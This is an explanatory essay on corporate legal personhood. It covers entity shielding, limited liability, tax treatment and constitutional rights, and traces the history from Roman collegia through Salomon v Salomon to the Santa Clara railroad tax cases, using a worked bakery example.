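# Corporate Personhood: Its Legal History, Its Tax Consequences and the Comparison with AI Systems

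## What it means for a firm to be a legal person

Corporate personhood is the legal rule that a firm can own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and owe tax in its own name, separately from the people who own it, manage it or work for it. Almost every country has the rule in some form, and most commerce depends on it. Critics blame it for letting firms escape tax, shielding owners from liability for the harm their firms do, and giving companies rights that belong to human beings.

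A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. A human being with this status is called a natural person. The legal philosopher Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, points out that even a newborn can own a house and win damages, though someone else has to run the lawsuit. Companies, universities and states are artificial persons, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand as non-human legal persons. Human beings now have legal personhood simply because they are human, while anything else has it only because a legal system chose to grant it. Calling a firm a legal person therefore doesn't imply that it thinks, feels or matters morally.

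American lawmakers routinely use "person" to include firms. Under the opening section of the U.S. Code (2012), the words "person" and "whoever" in a federal statute cover corporations, companies and partnerships as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. A law that fines "whoever" dumps waste in a river therefore applies to a chemical company without naming it. The rule has lasted partly because legal personality allows others to take a firm to court, as well as allowing the firm to bring its own cases.

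### One company and two owners

Suppose Nora and Piet open a bakery in Delaware, the state whose company law governs many of the largest American firms. They create a corporation under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* by filing a certificate with a state office. The certificate must state the corporation's name, a local address and agent, the number of shares, the filer's details, and a purpose, which can simply be "any lawful act or activity". The name must include a word such as "company" or "incorporated". Officials can waive this requirement for a corporation with at least $10 million in assets, unless the name could be mistaken for a human being's. Nora and Piet choose the name Harbor Bread, Inc., and each pays $30,000 for half the shares.

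The company now has the ordinary powers that the Delaware Code gives every corporation. It can own property, so the ovens belong to Harbor Bread. Nora holds half the shares, but she does not own half of any oven and cannot take one for herself. The company can also make contracts. The lease on the shop is between the landlord and the company, even though Nora signed it. The company can sue the miller for delivering spoiled flour, and it can be sued by a customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in the rye.

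Suppose Nora and Piet own a bakery through a Delaware corporation, and Piet dies. His shares go to his daughter, and the corporation keeps the lease, the ovens and its case against the miller, because a Delaware corporation lasts indefinitely unless its certificate sets an end date. If Nora and Piet had owned everything directly, Piet's heirs might now own a share of each oven, and the landlord would have lost one of his two tenants. This convenience probably explains more than any theory does about why the law still treats firms as persons. It depends on keeping the firm's property separate from the owners' property, which scholars call asset partitioning.

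The company acts through natural persons, who sign, bake and testify on its behalf, and the statute gives it the power to appoint them. Its powers are also limited. A corporation formed under Delaware's general law cannot issue banknotes or take deposits, and it needs the approval of the state's education department before it can grant degrees.

A company can have a single person behind it. Kurki's example is Mary, a vet who puts her practice into a one-person corporation, Mary Inc. She now has two "legal masks", one for her private affairs and one for the business, and can sign a contract through either.

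### Personality, liability, rights and tax

Forming an American company usually brings legal personality, limited liability, a tax status and some constitutional rights. The law treats these four things as separate, and some firms have only some of them, though public argument tends to treat them as one thing called "corporate personhood".

Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's debts. If Harbor Bread fails with $20,000 in the bank and $200,000 in unpaid bills, the creditors share the $20,000 and write off the other $180,000. Nora and Piet lose the $60,000 they put in, but the creditors cannot take their houses. In Delaware this is only the default, and the founders can write a certificate that makes shareholders liable for the company's debts. Limited liability also does not protect owners from liability for their own acts. If Piet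 served bread that he knew to be contaminated, the victim could sue Piet as well as the company.

A Scottish partnership is a legal person, but its partners lack this protection. *Scottish partnerships*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, quotes the Partnership Act of 1890, under which a Scottish firm is "a legal person distinct from the partners of whom it is composed". The firm owes its own debts, but if its assets run out, the partners become liable "jointly and severally", according to HMRC's *Entity to be registered*. A creditor can then pursue any one of them for the whole shortfall. If Harbor Bread were a Scottish partnership with the same books, Nora alone could end up owing all $180,000.

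Delaware has a similar form, which shows even more plainly that a firm's legal personality is separate from its owners' liability. Under the *Delaware Revised Uniform Partnership Act*, a partnership is by default an entity distinct from its partners. It owns its own property and sues in its own name, but all the partners are liable for its obligations, although a creditor normally has to exhaust the firm's assets before reaching theirs. The partners can then file a statement that turns the firm into a limited liability partnership, which makes its new debts the firm's alone. The law treats it as the same partnership before and after the filing, even though the partners' liability has changed.

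The reverse combination exists in England and Wales, where an investor can have limited liability in a firm that has no legal existence apart from its partners. Harper Macleod's *The review of Scottish Limited Partnerships* explains that a limited partnership has some partners who run the business and others who only invest, and that the investors have limited liability so long as they stay out of management. Such a firm is a legal person in Scotland, but HMRC notes in its guidance on registering these firms that it is not one in England and Wales.

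A firm's tax treatment can also be separated from its legal personhood. An ordinary American corporation pays an entity-level tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay again when they receive dividends. A company that qualifies can opt out by becoming what the IRS, the American tax agency, calls an S corporation. Its profit is then reported on the owners' personal tax returns, which is known as pass-through taxation. If Harbor Bread becomes an S corporation and earns $80,000, Nora and Piet each report $40,000, and for the most part the company itself pays no federal income tax. The company still owns the ovens and still shields their houses. To qualify, a company can have no more than 100 shareholders and only one class of stock, and no shareholder can be a partnership, another corporation or a non-resident foreigner. A Scottish partnership is a legal person too, but HMRC says its personality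 has "very few consequences for tax purposes", because Parliament wrote special rules to keep Scottish and English partners on an equal footing.

Corporations can also have constitutional rights, which they can invoke against the state. Harbor Bread's power to own an oven comes from a Delaware statute, but its right to spend money on an election campaign comes from the US Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment in *Citizens United* (2010). A corporation can have ordinary legal powers and still lack a constitutional right. American companies can own property, make contracts and sue like anyone else, but they cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, which the courts reserve for human beings. Kurki describes constitutional personhood for business corporations as mostly an American doctrine, since European human rights law typically does not treat companies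 as rights-holders. This is slightly overstated, because the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". Still, Europe has had fully functioning companies without anything like the American fight over their political speech.

### Three theories of the corporation

Lawyers have three standard accounts of what a corporation is.

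The concession theory holds that a corporation is created by the state and has only the powers the state gives it. On this view, Harbor Bread can own ovens because Delaware allows it to, and Delaware could have given it fewer powers.

The aggregate theory holds that a corporation is shorthand for the people who compose it. On this view, Harbor Bread's rights are Nora's and Piet's rights, exercised under one name for convenience.

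The real-entity theory holds that a corporation is a real group agent, an organised body that makes its own decisions, and that the law recognises it rather than creates it. The bakery was already operating when Nora and Piet filed their certificate, so on this view Delaware recognised an existing agent.

The best-known statement of the concession view comes from the Supreme Court, which in the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819 described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Chesterman finds that the real-entity view appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators. That view has difficulty explaining Mary Inc., where there is no group to recognise. Kurki addresses this by distinguishing two senses of "corporation". The word can mean an organised group with a certain legal status, or only the bundle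 of rights and duties, which can attach to a single vet.

What a company is and what it should be allowed to do are different questions, so Kurki is right not to pick one theory and derive every answer from it. Someone might think that companies are real groups and also think that this gives them no constitutional rights. The same person might then use the aggregate theory for the constitutional question alone, and allow a company only those rights that its shareholders' own rights can justify.

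### Four complaints

Critics of limited liability object that it lets owners take the gains from a risky business and leave the losses with other people. "Corporate law already struggles with the moral hazards of limited liability," Chesterman writes, moral hazard being the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for it. Kurki asks whether owners can "exploit the limited liability structure of the corporation to avoid responsibility". The objection is to limited liability, which a legislature could cut back without changing a company's power to own property or to sue. Legal personality becomes relevant when companies own other companies, which Delaware permits. A parent company can put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary, and the parent is then a corporate shareholder whose losses are limited to its investment.

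Company groups are also at the centre of the tax complaint. Critics say that a multinational can split itself into dozens of legal persons, have them lend, license and sell to one another, and so make its profit appear wherever tax is lowest. They are objecting to tax status, in particular the practice of taxing each company in a group as though it were an independent business. HMRC's guidance on value added tax, a tax on sales, includes a small example of how two people can become six taxpayers. A Mr and Mrs X who own six shops in Scotland may register them as six different partnerships, provided that each has its own partnership agreement. The couple are doing nothing wrong, but a large group with good lawyers might use the same freedom to shift profits in the way critics describe.

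The complaint about rights is the most prominent in American politics. Tom Moore, a former chief of staff to a member of the Federal Election Commission, devised the legal theory behind Montana's Initiative 194, which withdraws the power to spend money on the state's elections from corporations, nonprofits and other "artificial persons". He expressed the concession theory when he told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, that a state that creates a corporation is "starting from nothing and deciding what to give the corporation". Voters approved the measure in November 2026, and it faced a legal challenge within three days, according to Bolton (2026), in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans’ support*.

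Moore is trying to restrict a constitutional right by changing the list of ordinary corporate powers, and the penalty for breaking the rule includes the loss of limited liability. The initiative thus deliberately links three parts of legal personhood that can be separated. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the same commission, thinks the manoeuvre will fail: "The Supreme Court isn't engaged in a semantic game." He accepts that states can set rules for corporations, but denies that a state can make them give up constitutional protections in exchange for the benefits of incorporation. One could agree with Moore about where companies come from and still think Smith has the stronger argument, because a government that is free to withhold a benefit is not always free to attach any condition it likes.

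The last complaint is that the whole idea is muddled. Kurki, who is not hostile to the concept, calls it "fraught with ambiguity". The philosopher John Dewey, quoted by Chesterman, was harsher in 1926, writing that theories of personality had "more than once operated to hinder rather than facilitate" the deciding of cases. He observed that courts and legislatures did their work without agreeing on what personality is, and sometimes without any theory at all. The objection is to the word "person" and to the habit of reasoning from the word to a result, for example that persons have free speech, a company is a person, and so a company has free speech. It does not dispute that the bakery can hold a lease and own ovens. Each time such an inference goes too far, a court or legislature has to add an exception. These exceptions build up into a kind of legal debt, like the technical debt programmers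 take on when they use an early shortcut and have to patch it for years.

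## How companies came to be separate persons, from Rome to 1897

The idea that a group can own things separately from its members is much older than the business company. Roman clubs had common funds and cathedral chapters had land, and each group had to keep its property as its members changed.

Roman law let clubs and fraternal associations (*collegia*) hold property of their own. The jurist Ulpian explained that a debt owed to such a body is not owed to its members, and that its members do not owe its debts. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) cites evidence that a member's personal creditors almost certainly could not claim the club's funds.

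The Romans also came close to inventing the business corporation. From the third century BC, groups of investors bid for state contracts to build public works, supply arms and collect taxes. By the first century BC the largest of these companies probably had hundreds of passive investors, who traded their shares, and a company carried on when one of them died. Hansmann and colleagues infer from the trading that an investor's private creditors had to leave the company's assets alone, since few people would buy into a firm that another investor's bankruptcy could break up. No surviving text confirms this. The form never spread to private business, perhaps because the state, as the only customer, could police the managers of these companies, while investors in private businesses had nobody to do that for them. The emperors took over much of the work, and these companies had disappeared by the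 end of the second century AD.

The medieval church had to decide whether it could excommunicate a whole community. Pope Innocent IV, a trained lawyer, ruled this out in 1245 because the penalty would fall on innocent members. In his writing on church law, he treated a chapter of clergy as a *persona ficta*, a fictional person, which allowed one representative to take an oath for all its members.

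In 1612 English judges had to decide whether a hospital could own land before it had opened. Thomas Sutton, a coal owner, had obtained a royal charter for a hospital and school in London and transferred land to its governors. He died before it opened, and his heir claimed the estate, arguing that there was no hospital to receive it. The judges in *Sutton's Hospital* upheld the gift. According to Edward Coke's report of the case, the king's charter was enough to create the corporation, and the powers to hold property and to sue came with it automatically. Coke added that because corporations "have no souls", they could not commit treason or be excommunicated.

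Merchants needed permanent organizations later than charities did. Members of the early trading companies divided the cargo and withdrew their money after each voyage. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, needed fleets and overseas posts that no single voyage could pay for. Its charter allowed investors to withdraw after ten years, but the Dutch government cancelled that right in 1612, and Hansmann and colleagues date the company's perpetual existence to 1623. An investor who wanted cash could instead sell his shares without asking the other owners, and the company kept its ships. The English East India Company later copied this arrangement.

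### Asset partitioning, with numbers

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that the law of companies and partnerships gives investors and lenders one thing that private agreements can't practicably provide, which is a partition between the firm's assets and its owners' assets. Limited liability protects the owners' property from the firm's creditors, while entity shielding protects the firm's property from the owners' personal creditors. Most writers had concentrated on limited liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman thought was a mistake.

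Suppose Nora is the sole owner of a bakery that has $100,000 in assets and owes its suppliers $60,000. She also owes $80,000 to personal creditors after a divorce, and she has no other property. She stops paying everyone.

Without entity shielding, a single pool of $100,000 has to cover $140,000 of debt. Both groups can seize the ovens, and a court that divides the money in proportion to each debt will pay everyone about 71 cents on the dollar. With entity shielding, the suppliers are paid first and the personal creditors get what is left.

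| | Without entity shielding | With entity shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, owed $60,000, receive | $42,857 | $60,000 |
| Personal creditors, owed $80,000, receive | $57,143 | $40,000 |
| Extra interest the suppliers need | 3.2% | 0% |
| Extra interest the personal creditors need | 3.2% | 5.6% |

The interest figures assume that both groups put the chance of this collapse at one in ten, expect full payment otherwise, and only want to break even.

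The creditors together lose $40,000 either way. Entity shielding only moves $17,143 of that loss from the suppliers to the personal creditors, who charge more to cover it, so it isn't obvious that credit should get cheaper overall. Hansmann and Kraakman's answer is that lenders save on investigating borrowers. A flour merchant knows a lot about bakeries but nothing about Nora's marriage. If monitoring her private debts costs him $600 a year, he has to add a percentage point to the interest rate on a $60,000 loan. With entity shielding, he can ignore her divorce and lend based on the bakery's finances.

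This saving grows quickly with the number of owners. Without entity shielding, a supplier to a company with 10,000 shareholders would have to check the private debts of all of them and every other business they had invested in, and check again whenever somebody sold a share.

Even when the suppliers have first claim, an owner's personal creditors can still harm a co-owner by forcing a sale. Suppose Piet owns half the bakery, and the $100,000 is its value as a working business, while its assets would fetch only $65,000 at auction. If Nora's creditors force a sale, the suppliers take $60,000 and each owner's half falls from $20,000 to $2,500. Piet loses $17,500 because of Nora's divorce. Her creditors would gain little from the auction, but they could threaten one to make Piet buy them off. If the bakery is a corporation, they can take Nora's shares, with whatever dividends and votes come with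 them, but they cannot use a half share to break up the business.

Hansmann and colleagues say a firm has weak entity shielding when its creditors have first claim on its assets, as in an ordinary partnership. The shielding is strong when the firm is also protected against a forced break-up, as in a business corporation. It is complete in a charity, where the creditors of the people it helps have no claim on its assets. None of these forms requires limited liability, which made no difference to the sums above because Nora had nothing else to seize.

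Entity shielding also makes some cheating easier. Nora could move her savings into the bakery just before defaulting on a personal loan. Preventing this requires decent accounts and courts that can reverse such transfers. Giving the firm's creditors first claim is also hard to administer without a working bankruptcy system. These requirements probably explain why the protection came late to England. The Court of Chancery gave a partnership's creditors first claim on its assets in *Craven v Knight* (1683), after Parliament had spent more than a century building a bankruptcy system.

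### Capital lock-in

A firm's owners can endanger it as much as their creditors can, by taking money out of it. In *Locking in Capital*, Blair (2003) argued that American businesses incorporated in the nineteenth century mainly to stop investors and their heirs from doing this. Under this arrangement, known as capital lock-in, the board decides whether any money goes back to shareholders once they have paid for their shares.

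Blair's best example is the Singer sewing machine company. Isaac Singer, a former actor, bullied a series of partners out of the business, one of them in exchange for forty sewing machines. His last partner, the lawyer Edward Clark, was harder to bully. By 1860 they were selling 13,000 machines a year. Then the public learned that Singer had children with four women, only one of whom he had married, and he fled to England. Clark realised that when Singer died, his many heirs would fight over his half of the partnership and might force its sale.

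Clark took three years to persuade Singer to incorporate. In 1863 the new company took over 22 patents and assets of $550,000, and each man received 40% of the shares. They agreed that neither would be president while the other was alive. Singer's heirs could now inherit shares without being able to claim the factory. The business had plenty of cash and almost no debt, so Clark was not looking for new capital or limited liability.

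Other evidence also suggests that limited liability was not the main reason people formed corporations. Massachusetts passed a general incorporation act for manufacturers in 1809 that gave shareholders unlimited liability, and California did not adopt limited liability until 1931. Blair accepts that limited liability mattered for share markets, but people were seeking corporate charters before they could count on limited liability.

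Some large firms managed without incorporating. The du Ponts ran their gunpowder business as a family partnership for most of a century. Andrew Carnegie made his partners sign an "Iron Clad Agreement", under which a partner who left had to accept the value shown in the firm's books for his share, paid in instalments. It worked until Carnegie tried to use it against Henry Frick in the late 1890s. Frick sued, and the settlement put the business into a corporation in 1900. These cases suggest that firms could lock in capital without incorporating, at least when they were run by a close family or a very dominant partner. Corporate lock-in can also harm minority shareholders in private companies, who may be unable either to sell their shares or to make the board pay a dividend.

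### Could contract, partnership or trust have done the same?

Ribstein challenged Blair's account in *Should History Lock in Lock-in* (2005), and Hansmann and colleagues accept only part of it. Partners have long been able to promise one another not to withdraw, although courts were sometimes reluctant to enforce such a promise forever. But the promise does not bind a partner's personal creditors, who never agreed to it.

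To get entity shielding by contract, every owner would have to obtain a waiver from every present and future personal creditor. Each waiver would make that owner's borrowing more expensive while benefiting all the owners, so everyone would be tempted to skip a few, and nobody could check. Mortgaging the firm's assets to its creditors doesn't work well either. Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that American law required the paperwork to name each secured creditor, so a firm would have had to file again almost every time it took on a new creditor.

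The trust was a much better substitute for incorporation. In the 1680s, English promoters who could not get a charter began combining a partnership with a trust, in which trustees held the business's property for the investors. The trustees' own creditors could not seize that property, and the investors' creditors probably could not force its sale. In 1720 Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned these companies from selling shares, but the authorities tried to enforce the ban only once in the rest of the century, and the companies flourished.

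Hansmann and Kraakman deal with this by counting trust law as organisational law. That is a little too convenient, because if every rule that separates assets counts as organisational law, it is true by definition that only organisational law can separate them. But they are right on their main point, that some rule has to bind creditors who never consented and private agreements can't supply it. The rule doesn't have to call the firm a person, though, and English investors did without the word for well over a century. Not everyone accepts that creditors are central. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, describes asset partitioning as the dominant theory among business law scholars and offers commitment as an alternative.

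### The Islamic comparison

The economist Timur Kuran thinks the Middle East had trouble building large businesses because its law did not treat a firm as separate from its owners. *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2005) explains that classical Islamic law recognised only natural persons. In the 1850s investors were still using forms of partnership that had hardly changed since about the year 1000. *Legal Roots of Economic Underdevelopment in the Middle East* (Kuran, 2011) reports that these partnerships usually had two members and rarely more than six. If one died before the venture was complete, the partnership's assets had to be sold, so partners routinely faced the kind of risk that Clark feared from Singer's heirs.

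In *Why the Islamic Middle East Did not Generate an Indigenous Corporate Law*, Kuran (2004) argues that early Muslim jurists wanted to build a single community and had no use for a legal device that might encourage factions. Services meant to last indefinitely were provided through the waqf, a kind of trust, which he argues absorbed resources that might otherwise have created a demand for corporations. Later businesses were too small to lobby for a better legal form. He adds that rulers saw no merchant organisations worth exploiting and so had no reason to offer them a corporate form.

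This test has a few problems. Kuran thinks that small firms and the absence of the corporation reinforced each other. England also complicates the comparison, because Parliament usually refused charters to manufacturers during the Industrial Revolution, and partnerships remained the dominant form of business for about fifty years after incorporation became generally available. A country could evidently grow rich before most of its firms were corporations, though England did have the trust, and its partnerships had entity shielding. The waqf was a poorer substitute for the corporation, since it was rigid and did not clearly separate the trustee's property from its own.

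Zhang and Morley, in *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*, put more weight on the state, arguing from late imperial China and the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire that corporations depend on a government able to apply uniform rules. On this view, the missing legal concept was only part of the problem, because a company law is of little use to investors if no court can enforce it against strangers. The Islamic case is therefore consistent with the theory of asset partitioning but is not strong evidence for it.

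### American charters and federal courts

In the early United States a corporation normally needed its own charter from a legislature, which raised the worry that the legislature might take it back. In 1816 New Hampshire rewrote Dartmouth College's royal charter of 1769 to bring the college under state control, and the old trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College* (1819) the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, and that the Constitution barred the state from impairing it. Chief Justice John Marshall took the concession view, that a corporation exists only by government grant, yet his opinion stopped the state from taking back what the Crown had granted. Justice Joseph Story noted that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it, and many states began to do so.

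Companies also wanted access to federal courts, where they expected less favouritism towards locals. The Constitution opens those courts to disputes between "citizens of different States", but it was unclear whether a company could be a citizen. In *Bank of the United States v Deveaux* (1809), the bank sued Georgia officials who had seized its money to pay a state tax. Marshall wrote that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but he allowed the case because the court could consider the citizenship of the bank's members, who came from other states.

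This shortcut soon caused trouble. The Court had already ruled in 1806 that no one on one side of such a case could come from the same state as anyone on the other. A single shareholder from the opponent's state could therefore keep a company out of federal court, or let it avoid being sued there. In *Letson* (1844) a New Yorker sued a South Carolina railroad, which objected that some of the people behind it were New Yorkers too. The Court rejected the objection and treated the railroad as a citizen of the state that had created it.

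Some judges disliked calling a company a citizen. In *Marshall v Baltimore and Ohio Railroad* (1853), a lobbyist's suit for his fee, the Court went back to talking about a company's members, but it presumed that all the shareholders lived in the company's home state and would not hear evidence that they didn't. In practice, this still made the company a citizen. Congress wrote corporate citizenship into a statute in 1958, but federal courts still determine the citizenship of a limited liability company, a newer form of business, by tracing its members one by one.

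Citizenship in these cases decided only which court would hear a dispute, but the cases still made it easier to run a company across state lines. The Fourteenth Amendment came up later, in *Santa Clara* (1886). Pollman (2021) argues in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* that decisions about corporate rights helped shape the American corporate form during the century.

### Incorporation for everyone, and Mr Salomon

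Separate charters were slow to get and easy to ration. Parliament issued only ten between 1630 and 1680, partly because established firms wanted to keep rivals out. General incorporation acts let businesses incorporate by filling in a form instead. New York passed one for textile makers in 1811, when Britain had cut off the supply of cloth, and twenty-three American states passed general acts between 1836 and 1859. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, treats these acts as a rare case of legislators voluntarily giving up control over business. The United States had issued 335 business charters by 1800, and by 1890 it had nearly 500,000 business corporations.

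Britain allowed incorporation by registration in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. Its law also gave companies what *Contractual Freedom and Corporate Governance in Britain* (Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux, 2017) calls an extraordinary degree of contractual freedom. But the Companies Act of 1862 required at least seven members, which raised the question of whether all seven had to have a real stake in the business.

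In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London boot maker, sold his business to a new company for about £39,000. He took most of the price in shares and in £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. He held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each. The company failed within about a year. The debentures had to be repaid first, which left nothing for the ordinary trade creditors, who were owed more than £7,000. The liquidator, who was winding up the company, argued in court that Salomon should pay its debts himself.

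The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the company was merely Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal also found against him and regarded the scheme as an abuse of the Act. By the time he reached the House of Lords, the official report listed him as a pauper. The Lords unanimously reversed both rulings in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which was decided in November 1896 but is usually dated 1897, after the volume that printed it.

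Lord Halsbury thought the main question was whether Salomon's company "was a company at all". The Act required seven members with a share each, but did not require them to be independent of one another or to hold a substantial stake. Judges had no right to add such conditions. If the company was real, the business belonged to it, and Salomon was not liable for its debts just because he controlled it. If it was not real, it could not be his agent, because there would be nothing to act for him. The Lords also found no fraud. Salomon had registered the company openly, and the trade creditors could have discovered whom they were dealing with.

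McQueen (2025), in *Life without Salomon*, questions the case's iconic status, and companies had indeed been separate persons long before it. *Salomon* settled that one man could own nearly all of a company's shares without being liable for its debts. This fits Hansmann and Kraakman's theory, in which a business with one owner can benefit from a separate pool of assets as much as a business with many. But in the theory that pool is reserved for the firm's creditors, and Salomon had used the debentures to rank ahead of the others. Lord Macnaghten, who ruled for him, called it "a great scandal" that debenture holders generally "sweep off everything" when a company fails.

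## The railroad tax cases and the Fourteenth Amendment, 1868 to 1910

By the time Aron Salomon won his appeal in London, American railroad companies had gained protection under a national constitution, which his company never had. They gained it through property tax disputes with California counties.

The states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, after the Civil War, to secure the rights of freed slaves. It bars states from depriving "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means fair notice and a hearing. It also bars them from denying any person within their jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws", which limits how far a state can treat similar people differently. The amendment does not define "person".

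### California's mortgage rule

California adopted a new constitution in 1879, when many Californians thought the railroads had become too powerful. The constitution treated a mortgage as a share in the mortgaged property for tax purposes, so the owner of a mortgaged farm paid tax on the farm's value minus the mortgage, and the lender paid tax on the mortgage. But it made an exception for "railroad and other quasi public corporations", which owed tax on the full value of their property, however much they had borrowed against it.

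US Supreme Court justices then also had to hear cases in the federal circuit courts, and Justice Stephen Field did so in California. In the circuit court case *County of Santa Clara v. Southern Pac. R. Co.* (1883), he imagined two neighbouring tracts of land, each worth $100,000 and carrying a $50,000 mortgage, with a tax rate of 2%.

| | Individual's tract | Railroad's tract |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $100,000 | $100,000 |
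| Mortgage | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tax the owner pays | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Tax the lender pays | $1,000 | $0 |

Field pointed out that if the two owners swapped tracts, the tracts' valuations would change even though the land stayed the same. He called this kind of taxation the essence of tyranny.

That seems too strong. The state collected $2,000 on each tract, and the rule only changed who paid it. A lender who expected a $1,000 tax bill could charge the farmer another $1,000 in interest, leaving him no better off than the railroad. California also had a practical reason to treat railroads differently. A county could usually find the bank that held a farmer's mortgage, but some of the railroads' lenders lived in other states, and the Supreme Court had held in 1873 that a state could not tax bonds held by non-residents. If the railroads had been able to deduct their debts, nobody might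 have paid tax on a large part of their property.

The Southern Pacific Railroad had mortgaged its property for $32.5 million in 1875 and still owed $30.9 million. In 1881 the state valued its Californian railway at $11.7 million. The mortgage also covered about 11 million acres of land, so the debt and the valuation aren't directly comparable. Still, Field reckoned that if an individual had owned the railway with the same mortgage, the deduction would have left the lenders owing all of the tax. The railroads refused to pay, and the counties sued.

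### San Mateo and Conkling's journal

San Mateo County's suit came first. In *The Railroad Tax Cases* (1882), the Southern Pacific argued before the circuit court that the mortgage rule denied it equal protection and that the method of valuation denied it due process. A state board valued any railroad that ran through more than one county, and the board did not have to notify the company or hear its objections. Other taxpayers could challenge their valuations before a county board.

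The county replied that the amendment existed to protect freed slaves and that a corporation was not a person. It also argued that a state could tax different classes of property differently, and that California had made the tax rules a condition of allowing railroad companies to exist.

Field ruled for the railroad on both points. He accepted that Congress had been thinking of freed slaves, but said the amendment's words applied more broadly, just as the amendment abolishing slavery would protect a white slave. California could set different rates for different kinds of property, but here it used a single rate and valued property differently depending on the owner. The state could also attach conditions to a corporate charter, but could not make a company give up constitutional protection for its property.

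Field relied on the aggregate theory of personhood, reasoning that a company's property is in substance its shareholders' property, so an unfair tax on the company is an unfair tax on them. He thought it would be "a most singular result" if people lost the amendment's protection by joining a corporation. This reasoning also limited the ruling to the protection of companies' property. Field accepted that the lives and liberties of shareholders were not the life and liberty of the company, and that companies did not have all the privileges of citizens.

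This is hard to reconcile with ordinary company law, in which shareholders do not own the company's property or owe its debts. In *We the Corporations*, Winkler (2018) observes that judges very rarely look through a company to its shareholders in business cases, but have often done so when a company claims constitutional rights. He concludes that corporate personhood played only a secondary part in the growth of those rights. Judges have more often let companies claim the rights of their members, and those who insisted that a company was a separate person were usually trying to limit its rights.

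Field was not a detached judge. In a private letter to the legal scholar John Norton Pomeroy, he said he had urged the railroad's managers to hire Pomeroy. Pomeroy later argued the railroad's side in San Mateo, with Field on the bench.

The case reached the Supreme Court in December 1882, and the railroad sent Roscoe Conkling to argue it. Conkling was a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment. Earlier that year he had turned down a seat on the Supreme Court after the Senate confirmed him. He told the justices that the drafters had meant to protect companies as well as freed slaves. An early draft protected "citizens", he said, and the committee changed the word to "persons" to include corporations. He produced an unpublished journal of the committee's meetings as proof.

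The story was false. Winkler finds that the drafters had no such plan and never changed the wording as Conkling described. According to Boston University, Conkling's colleagues discovered that the journal did not support him, and he was not on the railroad's legal team in its later cases. Some historians still believed him, including Charles and Mary Beard, who repeated the story in 1927 as evidence that the drafters had secretly written protection for business into the amendment.

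The dates don't support the view that corporate rights rest on Conkling's lie, because Field had ruled for the railroad in September 1882, three months before Conkling spoke. When Field quoted Conkling in his 1883 opinion, he chose a different argument, that the amendment's words should also right wrongs its framers "never saw". That argument doesn't depend on whether anyone on the committee had thought about companies. Conkling may still have reassured some of the other justices.

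### Santa Clara and the fences

A procedural problem kept the Supreme Court from deciding the San Mateo case, so the question came back in a suit by Santa Clara County, which claimed $13,366.53 in tax for 1882. Two other suits came with it. The railroads offered six defences:

1. They served the federal government by carrying mail and troops, so a state could not tax their franchises.
2. The mortgage rule denied them equal protection.
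3. California's legislature had not properly passed one of the tax statutes.
4. The state board had made no valid assessment.
5. The counties could not collect interest before judgment.
6. The board had included fences in its valuation, which it had no power to do.

Field had rejected the first defence in the circuit court and accepted the second. In January 1886 the Supreme Court heard four days of argument, almost all of it about the Constitution, but it decided the case on the ground that the state board had wrongly included the railroad's fences in its assessment.

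In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the state board could value only a railroad's franchise, roadway, roadbed, rails and rolling stock, and that county officials had to value everything else. The board had deliberately included the fences between the railway and the neighbouring land, at $300 a mile. The county's lawyer, Delphin Delmas, argued that a fence is as much a part of a railway as a railing is of a bridge, and that anyone who bought his garden would expect to get the fence with it. Harlan disagreed. California's code listed fences as "improvements", and the state's supreme court had already ruled that ferries with railway tracks on their decks were not part of the roadway, though they were more plausibly part of it than a fence was.

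The board had valued the railway in Santa Clara County at $15,000 a mile, of which the fences made up about 2%. Harlan said the court could not subtract the fences and enforce the rest, because nobody had shown how many miles had fences, whether the board had counted one side of the track or both, or even whether the railroad owned the fences. The whole assessment therefore failed. Since that settled the case, he declined to rule on the constitutional questions.

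In a companion case decided the same day, *San Bernardino County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, Field agreed with the result but wrote that he regretted the Court's failure to decide whether the mortgage rule was constitutional. He warned that the question would "continue to come" until the Court answered it. The railroad had already paid San Bernardino the tax itself, so only penalties, interest and lawyers' fees were still in dispute.

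### Did a clerk invent the doctrine?

J.C. Bancroft Davis, the court official who published the Supreme Court's decisions, had once been president of a small railway. He began his report of *Santa Clara* with a headnote, a summary that is not part of the Court's opinion. In its first sentence, he wrote that the defendant corporations were "persons" under the equal protection clause, although the Court did not hold this in its opinion. According to a popular story, American companies owe their constitutional rights to Davis's mistake.

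Davis had a basis for this, though. His report, the U.S. Supreme Court's official one, also records what Chief Justice Morrison Waite said before the lawyers spoke. Waite said the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said.

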